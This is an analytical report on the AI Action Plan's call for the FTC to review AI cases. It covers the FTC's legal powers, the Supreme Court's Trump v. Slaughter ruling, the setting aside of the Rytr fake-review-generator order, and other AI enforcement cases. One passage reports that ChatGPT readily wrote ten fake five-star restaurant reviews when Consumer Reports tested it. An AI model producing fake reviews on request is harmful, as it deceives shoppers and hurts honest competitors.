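# The AI Action Plan's review of Federal Trade Commission cases on AI

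## What the Action Plan asked for and what the FTC can lawfully do

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the United States agency that protects consumers and competition by investigating businesses, suing them and issuing orders against them. On 23 July 2025 the White House published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", which contains more than ninety proposals for federal action on artificial intelligence (AI). One of them, the review directive, concerns the FTC. It appears under the heading "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation" in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archived copy of the text. The first of the directive's two sentences calls for a review of all FTC investigations "commenced under the previous administration", to make sure that none relies on "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". The second calls for a review of all FTC final orders,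 consent decrees and injunctions and, "where appropriate", for an effort to "modify or set-aside any that unduly burden AI innovation".

The review covers investigations only if the FTC opened them under President Biden, from January 2021 to January 2025, but it covers orders from any year. Neither part of the directive is limited to AI companies. Bloomberg Law's *FTC’s AI Enforcement Review Gives Companies Chance at Reprieve* (2025) put the number of orders, decrees and injunctions to review at "more than a dozen". That is about how many AI cases the FTC brought in the Biden years, but the figure is the reporter's interpretation, and the plan's wording is "all". Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, read the directive broadly. Zweifel-Keegan pointed out that every big technology company operates under an FTC consent decree, and that any of them might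 now argue that its decree hampers innovation.

The plan does not define an undue burden, as Meyer, Newby and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick noted in *Trump Administration Releases Sweeping AI Action Plan*. This leaves more unclear for orders than for investigations. In an investigation, the burden has to lie in the theory of liability, meaning the legal argument for why the company's conduct was unlawful. In an order, it could lie there or in what the company must do to comply. Meyer and colleagues gave the example of "algorithmic disgorgement", a remedy in which the FTC makes a company destroy models built from improperly obtained data. A company might argue that a milder remedy would be enough without challenging the FTC's legal theory.

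The directive also does not name any case, company or official, including Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden. The lists of Khan-era cases that soon circulated came from commentators. The directive does not specify who should do the review either. Neighbouring items begin by naming a lead agency (for instance, "Led by the Office of Management and Budget"), but this one begins with "Review". Zweifel-Keegan thought the FTC would most likely do the review, through its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, but could not rule out a White House office.

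### A recommendation with no deadline

President Trump ordered the plan on 23 January 2025, three days into the new term, in Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". He gave a group of White House officials 180 days to write an action plan that would "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). Hyperdimensional's *America's AI Action Plan*, a newsletter post by someone who worked on the plan, names its three authors: Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy; David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser.

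Trump's executive order also called for a review, but a narrower one than the Action Plan's. Trump told officials to identify actions that agencies had taken under Executive Order 14110, Biden's 2023 order on AI, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any that stood in the way of the new policy. This review hardly applied to FTC cases, because they rest on the FTC Act and not on Biden's order. The FTC's enforcement record came under review through the Action Plan.

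The Action Plan is weaker than an executive order, which is a formal command from the president to the executive branch and often sets deadlines. Lawyers at Lowenstein Sandler described the plan as "not self-executing", because agencies must act before anything in it happens, and McDermott Will & Schulte (2025), another law firm, called its contents "nonbinding policy goals". Trump signed three executive orders alongside the plan, on government purchases of AI, permits for data centres and exports of American AI. None of them covered the FTC item, so it had no formal command behind it and no deadline.

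The FTC nonetheless treated the recommendation as an instruction. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, which released the AI writing company Rytr from a consent order in December 2025, the commission wrote that the plan "requires" it to carry out the review. That is stronger than the plan's wording, which lists the review as one of several "Recommended Policy Actions" and does not say who should carry it out.

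### Section 5 and consent orders

The FTC can only do what its statute allows, whatever force the plan has. The most relevant provision is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The FTC (2025) sets out the tests for unfairness and deception in an overview of its powers, which it revised in the month the Action Plan was released.

A practice is deceptive if it involves a representation, omission or other conduct that is material and likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone or that any consumer was actually misled. If a company advertises an AI product as far more accurate than it is, the advertisement and the product's actual performance can be enough to show deception.

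An unfairness claim can cover conduct that involves no false statement, but it is harder to prove. The FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the injury outweighs any benefits to consumers or competition.

Because the unfairness test weighs benefits, someone can argue within the statute's own terms that an unfairness case burdens innovation, by pointing to what consumers gain from the product. The deception test has no such step, so a product's usefulness doesn't excuse a misleading claim about it. The phrase "unduly burden AI innovation" therefore fits unfairness cases much better than deception cases, although the plan doesn't distinguish between them.

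A case begins with an investigation, in which the FTC can demand documents, testimony and written answers. If the commissioners find "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, they may issue a complaint. The company can settle, or it can fight the complaint before an administrative law judge, with appeals to the full commission and then to a federal court. The FTC can also ask a federal court directly for an injunction.

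A company that settles an administrative complaint agrees to a consent order without admitting liability and gives up its right to have a court review the order. The FTC then invites public comment, normally for thirty days, before deciding whether to make the order final. A final order binds the company to specific requirements, whereas Section 5 sets a general standard for every business. A federal court can impose a civil penalty for each violation of the order.

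The FTC's orders are public, but it normally confirms that an investigation exists only in special circumstances, such as after the company has disclosed it. This makes the half of the review directive that covers investigations very hard to check from outside, because the FTC could drop an investigation on the ground that its theory of liability burdened AI innovation, without any public record.

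### How the FTC reopens an order

The FTC can end an investigation without any special procedure, but it must meet statutory requirements to cancel a final order. Section 5(b) of the FTC Act lets the commission alter, modify or set aside an order, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, if changed conditions of fact or law require it or if the public interest does. A burden on AI innovation is not a ground by itself, so to change an order under the directive, the FTC has to show that the burden meets one of those two grounds.

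Rule 3.72(b) of the FTC's Rules of Practice, which the commission summarised in the Rytr decision, sets out how it can reopen an order on its own initiative. If the commissioners think one of the grounds may apply, they must serve the company with an "order to show cause", which sets out the changes they propose and their reasons. The company has thirty days to file an answer. If it does not object, or objects without disputing the facts, the commissioners may decide the matter on the written submissions alone.

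If the company agrees to the change and waives its rights under the rule, the FTC can skip both the order to show cause and the thirty days. It still has to determine that the public interest calls for the change. Rytr gave that consent to a change that would release it from a ban.

The commissioners have a lot of room in making this determination. In the Rytr decision they cited a 1929 Supreme Court case for their "broad discretion" over what the public interest is, a 1967 appeals court ruling that reopening an order requires no higher standard of public interest than issuing it did, and the FTC's own practice of weighing the need to change an order against the need to keep it. A competitive burden on the company does not settle the question, and when the FTC (2000) clarified its test for companies that ask for relief, it dropped the term "affirmative need" because some people had taken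 it to mean the company's need to escape such a burden. Its notice in the Federal Register (2000) explained that benefits to people whom the order does not bind can be a reason to reopen it. An argument from innovation fits that description if somebody other than the company stands to gain.

Companies can also ask the FTC to reopen an order, under Rule 2.51. The version of the rule published by the FTC (2024) requires them to make a "satisfactory showing" that the change is warranted, lets the public comment on the request, and gives the commission 120 days from the filing to decide. Maneesha Mithal, a former associate director of the FTC's privacy division, told Bloomberg Law that the agency rarely reopened an order it had signed unless a business petitioned first.

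The difference affects the public, which can comment before a consent order becomes final and again when a company petitions to change it. But the steps the FTC described for reopening an order on its own initiative include no comment period, and if the company consents, no one with a formal role in the proceeding has a reason to object. The easiest orders to undo are therefore those that both the current commissioners and the company dislike, even if consumers or competitors value them.

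Injunctions and court-approved decrees are court orders, so the FTC can only ask the court that issued them to change them. This is presumably why the directive includes the word "seek".

### Who controls the commissioners

Because so much is left to the commissioners' judgment, it matters whom they answer to. Presidents have long chosen the FTC's chair, and the chairs have generally shared their priorities. But open instructions from the White House were "taboo", as Zweifel-Keegan puts it. Biden kept to this custom in his order on AI. He declared that the federal government would enforce existing consumer protection laws against AI harms, but he did not tell the FTC what to do with its cases.

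The custom had a basis in law. Congress gave the FTC five commissioners with seven-year terms, allowed no more than three from one party, and let the president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that limit on removal in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*.

In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. Khan had already resigned, as outgoing chairs usually do. Trump alleged no misconduct and told them that their service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. *Humphrey's Executor* was still precedent when the White House issued the review directive four months after the firings. By December 2025, when the FTC released Rytr from its order, the commission had two members, Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans.

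On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the limit on removing FTC commissioners violates the separation of powers, and it overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the FTC writes binding rules, investigates companies, judges cases in-house and sues in federal court, and that all of this is executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president. The majority left open the status of some other bodies, such as the Tax Court. The Court upheld similar protections against removal for Federal Reserve governors the same day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

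Roberts argued for presidential control mainly because it lets voters hold someone responsible. Voters can remove a president but not a commissioner, and they can judge a president fairly only if the president really directs the people who carry out the laws. Roberts added that agencies cut off from the president are still subject to politics, because they tend to become more dependent on Congress. On this view, the review directive is proper because the public elected a president who wanted lighter regulation of AI, and the FTC should follow that policy.

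In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that accountability matters but said Congress also wanted expertise, stability and even-handedness from an agency with power over individual companies. Congress feared that a president could turn such an agency against enemies or use it to do favours for allies. Sotomayor noted that presidents always had influence over the FTC. They picked its chair and shaped its budget, and its priorities shifted from one administration to the next. Without protection from removal, the rule on party balance means little, because a president can fire the other party's members. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, shared some of Sotomayor's concern and warned that a business out of favour with the White House could now face several agencies acting together.

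The argument that presidential control lets voters hold someone responsible is serious, but the review directive fits it poorly. Voters can hold a president to account only for what they can see, and the White House named no reviewer and set no standard, while much of the material consists of confidential investigations. Favouritism is also easier to imagine with consent orders than with general rules, because each order concerns a single company that may want something from the government.

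The ruling changed who can dismiss a commissioner but left Section 5(b) unchanged, so the FTC must still give notice, or obtain the company's waiver, and find a lawful ground before it cancels an order. A commissioner who thinks no such ground exists can still vote against cancellation, but now risks being dismissed for it. A later commission can also draw on a dissent. Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, then the Republican minority, dissented from the complaint against Rytr in 2024. Fifteen months later, when the FTC had no Democratic members left to dissent, it quoted Ferguson's dissent in releasing the company.

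## Rytr: the order that was set aside

Rytr LLC sells a generative AI writing assistant. Subscribers choose one of 43 "use cases", such as emails, blog posts or story plots, and the software drafts the text. From April 2021 the choices included "Testimonial & Review". On 25 September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr of breaking Section 5 by offering this option, and announced a settlement the same day. The case was one of five AI-related cases that the FTC announced together as Operation AI Comply. According to *Emerging Federal AI Strategy*, a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, it was the only one of the five in which the commissioners split 3–2 along party lines.

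### The tool and the evidence against it

To get a review, a user picked a language, a tone (such as "convincing" or "critical") and a level of creativity, then typed in a name, a title or a few keywords. The software returned up to three versions. The FTC's *Complaint* centrally alleges that the software made up facts. One user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", and got a review written as if by a delighted owner whose dog smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. Another asked about an inspection by "this roofing company near me", and got a review from a supposed roofer who had used the company for over two years. The FTC argued that anyone who posted such a review would almost certainly be posting something false, since the details had nothing to do with what the user had typed.

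The FTC also relied on the number of reviews that subscribers generated. Rytr charged $29 a month for unlimited output, including reviews. According to its records, 630 subscribers had generated more than 100 reviews each, 114 more than 1,000, and 24 more than 10,000. One subscriber generated over 83,000 reviews of particular packing and moving services. Another generated over 39,200 for "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, or nearly one a minute for the whole month. A third generated hundreds for garage door companies in thirteen cities. A subscriber who had signed up with a business email address generated thousands of reviews for a business of the same name.

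The FTC did not identify any of these reviews on a website. The complaint concerns only text that Rytr's software produced, and the FTC inferred from the quantity of text and its invented details that subscribers would post it.

The FTC brought two charges against Rytr. The first used the means and instrumentalities theory, under which a firm breaks Section 5 by giving others the means to deceive consumers. The FTC did not accuse Rytr of lying about its own product. The second charge was unfairness. The FTC argued that fake reviews cause shoppers to waste money and honest competitors to lose sales, and that shoppers cannot avoid the harm because the reviews look real. It saw no offsetting benefit because, it said, the tool had "no or de minimis reasonable, legitimate use".

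The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on 16 December 2024, barred Rytr for twenty years from selling or promoting any service dedicated to generating reviews or testimonials, or marketed as doing so. Rytr had to file a compliance report after one year, keep certain records and notify the FTC of changes to its corporate structure. The order required no payment and let Rytr keep its other 42 use cases. Rytr had withdrawn the review feature before the FTC announced the case.

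### The case for the dissenters

The two Republican commissioners divided the work. Ferguson answered the first charge, Holyoak the second, and each joined the other's dissent.

Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, traced the means and instrumentalities theory to *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery*, a 1922 Supreme Court case about a company that falsely labelled its clothing as wool. The company argued that it had deceived nobody, because the retailers knew the labels were false. The Court held it responsible anyway, because it had given the retailers the means to defraud shoppers. Ferguson argued that the theory had since applied mainly to two kinds of supplier. Some sold things that were deceptive in themselves or had no lawful purpose, like the punch boards that retailers used to run illegal lotteries. Others made false claims for people further down a sales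 chain to repeat, as the organisers of pyramid schemes do. Rytr had made no false claims, and an honest customer could use its tool to draft an honest review.

Ferguson accepted that the supplier of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses can be liable, but only if it "knows, or has reason to know" that the customer will use the product to break Section 5. In *Waltham Watch Co. v. FTC* (1963), a clockmaker licensed its famous name to a firm that used it to pass off other clocks as the clockmaker's own. An appeals court held the clockmaker liable because it knew about the fraud and did nothing. Without a knowledge requirement, Ferguson argued, the FTC could bring cases against the makers of pencils, printers and word processors. Copyright law has a similar limit. In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), the Supreme Court declined to hold the maker of Betamax video recorders liable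 for illegal copying, because the machines were capable of "substantial noninfringing uses".

Ferguson was not consistent about how much knowledge the FTC must prove. He begins his dissent with the standard "knows, or has reason to know" but ends by requiring the government to show that the defendant "knew" it was taking part in someone else's deception. The difference could decide the case for Rytr, because a company that never looks at its own records may have good reason to know about a deception without actually knowing about it.

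Holyoak's dissent, which appears in the Federal Register's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), treats the tool as a drafting aid. Holyoak asked why Rytr would offer three versions to compare if it meant people to post its output blindly. Holyoak argued that even an inaccurate draft can help, since a dog owner who reads that a shampoo reduces shedding may remember that the shedding got worse and say so in the review. Holyoak also thought the ban was too broad even if Rytr had broken the law, and warned that other companies read FTC settlements closely and may drop useful products to avoid similar cases.

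Both dissenters stressed that the complaint contained no published review, and Holyoak wrote that the FTC had no evidence of one. Her statement carries some weight because the commissioners had more information than was in the public complaint. If thousands of Rytr's reviews were online, searching review sites for text from the company's records might well have found some.

Ferguson conceded that the complaint might have been justified if the tool really had no legitimate use. The two sides therefore disagreed less about the law than about how people used a review generator, and the FTC had little direct evidence on that.

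### The case for the order

Consumer groups addressed this question in public comments. Consumer Reports (2024) found the drafting-aid account implausible. A customer review is meant to describe the customer's own experience, so an honest user would have had to replace most of the invented details with real ones, and would have saved little effort. An archived version of Rytr's website advertised "four easy steps" to a review, none of which was editing. Truth in Advertising (2024), a non-profit that monitors marketing, pointed out that Rytr aimed its advertising at companies and marketers. Consumers have no financial reason to pay for help with honest reviews, but a dishonest business can profit from fake ones.

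These arguments make misuse look likely, but they rest on the tool's design and marketing, not on what subscribers did with the text. Consumer Reports also overstated the first point when it wrote that users could not add their own details, because the form accepted keywords and phrases.

Consumer Reports argued that Rytr had both knowledge and reason to know, because subscribers were generating thousands of reviews for the same products. It also cited the FTC's successful case against QChex, which let customers create cheques on any bank account number without verifying that they controlled the account. QChex is a closer comparison to Rytr than pencils are. Its software had obvious lawful uses, but the FTC still won because QChex had not taken reasonable precautions against foreseeable fraud.

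Consumer Reports tested the same kind of request on ChatGPT, which readily wrote ten fake five-star reviews of a Washington restaurant. Consumer Reports argued that the law should treat general-purpose systems more leniently because they have far more benefits and are much harder to police. But the test also weakens the practical case for the order, because a business that wanted fake reviews could get them elsewhere. Banning Rytr's feature would probably not have reduced the supply much.

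The FTC (2024) responded to the comments when it made the order final, but did not change the order. The Consumer Federation of America and two other groups had asked it to make Rytr restrict output when prompts were clearly meant to generate reviews in bulk. The Center for AI and Digital Policy had asked for impact assessments and records of training data. The FTC considered the ban broad enough and the additional duties beyond the scope of the case.

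The critics included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and two trade associations, TechNet and the Software & Information Industry Association. They argued that the FTC was punishing a company merely for offering a service that others could misuse. The FTC replied by citing the 24 subscribers who had each generated over 10,000 reviews, and wrote that it had not concluded that every company offering a review generator would break the law. The majority was thus using the volume of reviews to distinguish Rytr from companies that merely sell a tool others could misuse. When Ferguson's side gained control of the FTC, it had to address that volume.

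### The reversal, step by step

On 22 December 2025 Ferguson and Meador voted 2–0 to set the order aside. The FTC reasoned that the complaint had not described a violation of Section 5, that the order therefore protected nobody, and that it burdened innovation. Most of the decision concerns the first point.

The commissioners listed three situations in which the means and instrumentalities theory may apply. In the first, a supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material to use on consumers. The commissioners found no allegation that Rytr had created such material, only that its customers might have. This is hard to reconcile with the allegation, in the unfairness charge, that Rytr "created false and deceptive written content for consumer reviews". The commissioners evidently regarded customers as the authors of what the software generated, but they did not explain why or discuss that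 allegation.

The theory can also apply when a product is inherently deceptive. The commissioners ruled this out because they held that a product with a legitimate use cannot be inherently deceptive, and they wrote that the complaint itself acknowledged such a use, which was generating a first draft that users could edit. But the paragraph they cited does not mention drafts or editing. In it, the FTC criticized the tool for producing "genuine-sounding, detailed reviews quickly and with little user effort". The drafting argument came from the dissents. It may be right, but the FTC had not conceded it in 2024. The commissioners also set a lower bar than the *Sony* ruling, which requires substantial lawful uses.

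The third situation, from *Waltham Watch*, is where the supplier knows or has reason to know that the customer will break the law. The commissioners wrote that the complaint came closest to this situation by alleging that some users generated "hundreds or even thousands of reviews". They found this insufficient because the FTC had not alleged that Rytr knew or should have known that anyone had used the reviews unlawfully, or that anyone had published them.

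The phrase "hundreds or even thousands" closely follows a general sentence in the complaint. But the same paragraph also gives the figures 10,000, 39,200 and 83,000, which the commissioners left out. The omission matters because the large figures are the hardest to explain innocently. Nobody has had 83,000 experiences with moving companies, and a business that generates thousands of reviews of itself isn't writing as a customer. The evidence was in Rytr's own records, and under a "reason to know" standard, a court could have asked what a reasonable company would have concluded from it.

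Rytr could have pointed out that the FTC did not allege that anyone at the company knew about these accounts, had looked at them or had received a complaint about them. Text that a subscriber generates in bulk may also go unused. The commissioners were right that the complaint skipped a step, but the FTC might have been able to supply it using the facts in the complaint. Even then, the volumes are evidence about a small number of heavy users, so they support a duty to cap output or monitor accounts, as some commenters wanted, better than a ban on the whole feature.

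The commissioners dealt more briefly with unfairness, finding that the FTC had not alleged facts showing that Rytr's tool caused or was likely to cause substantial injury. Since likely injury is enough, the FTC did not strictly need a published review. But it did need some basis for predicting injury, and it had inferred the harm from posting reviews directly from the number of drafts. The commissioners also criticised the FTC for dismissing the tool's benefits without "empirical or even qualitative evidence". They offered no such evidence of the benefits themselves, only the general point that consumers gain from new tools, although in a contested case the FTC would have had to prove its case.

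### The finding of undue burden

The commissioners did not examine how much the order burdened innovation, though the review directive might suggest they would. They reasoned that without a violation the order had no benefit for consumers, and that it "accordingly" burdened innovation unduly. *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, a post on the law blog Inside Privacy, summarises the reasoning in the same way, saying that the order had no benefit and "thus" was an undue burden.

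The order probably did little direct harm to Rytr. The company lost one of its 43 features, which it had dropped before the order existed, and its only scheduled compliance report was due six days before the reversal. The harm to other companies could have been greater, as Holyoak had warned. The commissioners quoted Ferguson's similar warning that such cases risk "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle". But Ferguson wrote that before the order took effect, and the commissioners named no company that had since delayed or abandoned a product.

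The burden finding therefore added nothing to the legal one. An order not based on a violation would be contrary to the public interest in any industry, and the commissioners could have set this one aside without the Action Plan. They also left open the harder question of what to do with an order that rests on a real violation but heavily burdens an AI company. The one AI case they cited with approval, against the "robot lawyer" company DoNotPay, involved deceptive claims about what a product could do.

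### How lawyers received it

Christopher Mufarrige, director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, defended the reversal in the FTC's announcement. Mufarrige argued that condemning a technology because someone could misuse it was "inconsistent with the law and ordered liberty". Broadband Breakfast's news report *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) was also favourable, saying that AI companies now knew the FTC would not treat a product as unlawful just because it could be misused.

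A lawyer writing in Advertising Law Updates (*No More Rytr's Block*) was more worried. The lawyer feared that the FTC was losing its independence and that companies can no longer rely on settlements if each new set of commissioners reopens the last one's cases. By the lawyer's count, the FTC reopened more orders in 2025 than in any earlier year. The lawyer was not worried about the legal analysis, calling the original theory "ambitious" and accepting that one could argue for the reversal in good faith.

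The FTC rarely reverses an order without a petition from the company. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* reports that the FTC had reopened a decision on its own initiative only "a handful" of times in the past 25 years. It nearly always did so to modify the order, not to cancel it. Rytr was an unusually easy candidate, however. DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025) reports that it was the only AI-related case Ferguson had voted against as a commissioner.

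### Warnings about fake reviews on the same day

Also on 22 December 2025, the FTC announced that its staff had sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations of the Consumer Review Rule. *FTC Warns 10 Companies About Their Consumer Reviews* (Gennaro, 2025) reported that the commissioners had adopted the rule unanimously in August 2024, when Khan was chair. The rule bans fake reviews, payment for positive or negative reviews, and several related practices, and a court can impose a penalty of up to $53,088 for each violation. The FTC did not name the companies. The template for its *Warning Letter* (2025) gives the example of a business that pays employees to collect five-star reviews from friends and family, which does not involve AI.

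The law firm DLA Piper considered the two announcements unrelated. Another firm, Fox Rothschild, saw a common policy in them, a shift in focus from the technology that can produce fake reviews to the people who publish them. That matches Ferguson's view that the law should punish people who lie with AI no differently from those who lie with "quill and parchment".

The rule forbids a business to "write, create, or sell" a review by someone who never used the product, but it defines a consumer review as one that somebody has submitted and a website has published. To apply the rule to a tool like Rytr's, the FTC would therefore have to connect the tool's output to reviews that appeared online, which its complaint against Rytr did not do.

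Pursuing publishers avoids that difficulty, since the published review is itself the evidence, but the FTC has to find the fake reviews first. Truth in Advertising warned in its comment on the Rytr order that even regulators can hardly tell fake reviews from real ones, and that AI makes this harder. A case against a supplier can stop many fake reviews at once, if the FTC can prove that customers are posting them.

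## The other AI cases from Khan's FTC

When the Action Plan came out, Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP thought the Rytr settlement was a good candidate for re-examination, but called the order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid the most notable AI order of the Khan years. Most of the remaining AI cases concerned false claims about what a product could do or how much money it would earn. The table lists the seven most relevant cases. A search of FTC records found no change to any of them that cites the Action Plan.

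| Case | What the FTC alleged | Vote to bring the case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | Its "robot lawyer" could not replace a human one | 5–0 | Final order: $193,000, a notice to subscribers, no such claims without evidence |
| Ascend Ecom | False promises of income from AI-run online shops, costing buyers at least $25 million | 5–0 | A federal court halted the scheme in 2024 and appointed a receiver while the case continued |
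| Ecommerce Empire Builders | False promises of income from "AI-powered" shops and training | 5–0 | A federal court halted the scheme in 2024 and appointed a receiver while the case continued |
| FBA Machine | False guarantees of income from shops using AI software | 5–0 | Settlement: ban on selling business opportunities, $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended |
| Evolv | Exaggerated claims about AI weapons scanners | 5–0 | Settlement: no unsupported claims; some schools could cancel contracts |
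| IntelliVision | Unsupported claims of accurate, unbiased face recognition | 5–0 | Final order: no such claims without reliable testing |
| Rite Aid | Harm to shoppers from careless use of face recognition | 3–0 | Five-year ban on face recognition, deletion of data, required safeguards |

### Companies accused of false claims

The first four belonged to Operation AI Comply, along with Rytr. DoNotPay told customers they could "sue for assault without a lawyer". It also offered to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations, using only the customer's email address. According to the FTC, the company had not tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a lawyer and had not hired any lawyers. The commissioners made the order against DoNotPay final on 16 January 2025, four days before Trump took office. The company may still sell its software, but the FTC forbids it to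 advertise that the service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

In the three online-shop cases, AI was little more than a selling point. Ascend Ecom charged customers tens of thousands of dollars to open shops on sites such as Amazon and Walmart, and tens of thousands more for stock. Ecommerce Empire Builders charged up to $35,000 for a ready-made shop. FBA Machine's sales agents described its business as "risk-free". The FTC alleged that customers rarely earned the promised income, and that Ascend threatened to withhold its "guaranteed buyback" from those who posted bad reviews.

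Khan's FTC sued FBA Machine and its owner, Bratislav Rozenfeld, in June 2024, and the agency continued the case after she left. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) includes the resulting settlement among the actions that show the present commission's approach. The settlement permanently bans the defendants from selling business opportunities. The $15.7 million judgment nearly matches the $15.9 million that the FTC said customers had lost, but customers will probably not recover it all, because the settlement suspends part of the judgment based on what the defendants can pay.

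Evolv and IntelliVision sold working technology, so their cases bear more directly on AI innovation. Evolv makes security scanners for the entrances of schools and stadiums. In November 2024 the FTC alleged that Evolv had overstated how well the scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless objects. At one school a scanner missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. The settlement required no payment. A week later the FTC accused IntelliVision of claiming without adequate evidence that its face recognition software had no racial or gender bias. It also disputed the company's claim to have trained the software on millions of faces, saying the faces belonged to about 100,000 people.

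Ferguson voted for all these cases, and his reasons explain why the two parties could agree on them. According to the IAPP, he wrote that the FTC was only holding AI companies to the "standards for honest-business conduct that apply to every industry", and that this was not "the regulation of AI qua AI". Khan had made a similar point when she announced Operation AI Comply, saying there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". In DoNotPay, she joined the concurring statement by Holyoak, a Republican.

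Commissioners decide a deception case by comparing what the company said with what it could support with evidence, so they don't need to agree on how good a technology should be or how people should use it. This worked even for a contested word like "bias". Ferguson supported the IntelliVision case but wrote separately that the FTC was not settling what bias in an algorithm means. IntelliVision needed evidence because it had chosen to make a claim about bias.

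Such cases also have an economic rationale. Mufarrige (2026) said in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* that in any new market "addressing deception is critical to fostering broad adoption". Buyers who cannot tell a working product from a bad one may avoid both, which hurts honest sellers too. On this reasoning, an order against false advertising helps innovation.

Cancelling DoNotPay's order would not let the company make false claims, because Section 5 would still forbid them. Its competitors, which are under no order, also need evidence for what they advertise. That makes it hard to call the main duty in these orders an undue burden, though a company could still object to an order's paperwork or to how long it lasts.

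### Rite Aid and the use of face recognition

The Rite Aid case was about face recognition, not advertising. The FTC alleged that from 2012 to 2020 the company used the technology in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other trouble. Two contractors helped it build a database of "persons of interest" with tens of thousands of images. Many were poor-quality images from security cameras, employees' phones or news stories. When the software matched a customer's face to one of these images, it alerted the staff.

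The system produced thousands of false matches. It sometimes matched a customer to someone Rite Aid had added to the database over an incident thousands of miles away, and it flagged the same person at dozens of stores across the country. Employees acting on false alerts followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police, and accused some of theft in front of their families. False matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas than in mainly white areas.

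The FTC argued that Rite Aid had used face recognition carelessly, not that shops may never use it. The company did not ask its vendors whether anyone had tested the software for accuracy, track how often it was wrong, or prevent the use of poor images. It later switched to a system that let employees report a "bad match", but did not make sure they did.

These allegations fit the unfairness test much better than those against Rytr. The injuries had already happened, and to identifiable people. Shoppers could not reasonably avoid these injuries, because Rite Aid did not tell them about the system and discouraged employees from mentioning it. The FTC also did not need the means and instrumentalities theory, because Rite Aid's own staff had confronted the customers. Under their reasoning in the Rytr decision, the commissioners would struggle to conclude that this complaint described no violation.

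The weighing of benefits is more open to dispute. Stores lose money to theft, and a system that reliably identified repeat offenders could protect staff and keep prices down. Rite Aid said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the face recognition allegations, according to Claims Journal's *Rite Aid Banned from Facial Recognition Tech Use For 5 Years* (2023). It described the system as a pilot that it had run in a limited number of stores and ended before the FTC began to investigate. Because the company settled, no court ruled on who was right.

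The remedy is easier to criticize than the theory. Besides the five-year ban, Rite Aid had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and tell its contractors to do the same. Lawyers at Fenwick had identified this kind of deletion, known as algorithmic disgorgement, as a possible undue burden. If Rite Aid uses any automated biometric system, the order also requires it to notify people it enrols, investigate complaints in writing, and stop using the system if it cannot control the risks. A critic could accept these safeguards and still ask why the FTC also needed a ban. Software improves, and the ban would apply even to a product far more accurate than the one Rite Aid misused.

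Rite Aid's record is the answer to that criticism. The company was already under a 2010 FTC order to protect personal data, and the FTC alleged that it had broken that order by failing to supervise its contractors. Safeguards alone are a poor remedy for a company that has not followed the ones it was already required to have. The ban is also temporary and applies only to Rite Aid, so other retailers can use the better software.

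Civil liberties groups hoped the case would have a wider effect. In the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using AI facial recognition following abuses* (2023), the center's John Davisson called the case "groundbreaking" and said that many other businesses were secretly screening customers with unproven tools. A supporter of the review directive might worry about this wider effect, since a retailer's lawyers could advise against using face recognition at all. Zweifel-Keegan gave some reason to doubt that they would, noting that the required safeguards reflected standard industry practice.

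The current administration might object most to the racial comparison in the FTC's case against Rite Aid. In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to avoid, as far as the law allows, "disparate-impact" liability, which is based on unequal effects rather than intent. But the commissioners could drop the comparison without losing the charge, because a false accusation of theft injures a shopper of any race.

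Neither Ferguson nor Holyoak voted on the case, because the commission had only three members at the time, all Democrats. Ferguson's support for the deception cases is therefore little evidence of his view of this one. Mufarrige's speech suggests that the current leadership would ask for more proof of harm. He called for better evidence on when the harm from a company's data practices outweighs the benefits, and said the FTC must balance innovation against potential harms in young industries such as AI. He did not mention the Rite Aid order.

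Cancelling Rite Aid's settlement would take two steps, because both a court injunction and an FTC order are in place. A federal judge entered the injunction on 26 February 2024, and only the court can lift it. The commissioners then rewrote the 2010 order on 5 March. According to the decision in the FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*, the company agreed to the reopening and waived its right to an order to show cause. The FTC later used the same procedure to release Rytr from its order, but in Rite Aid's case it made the order stricter.

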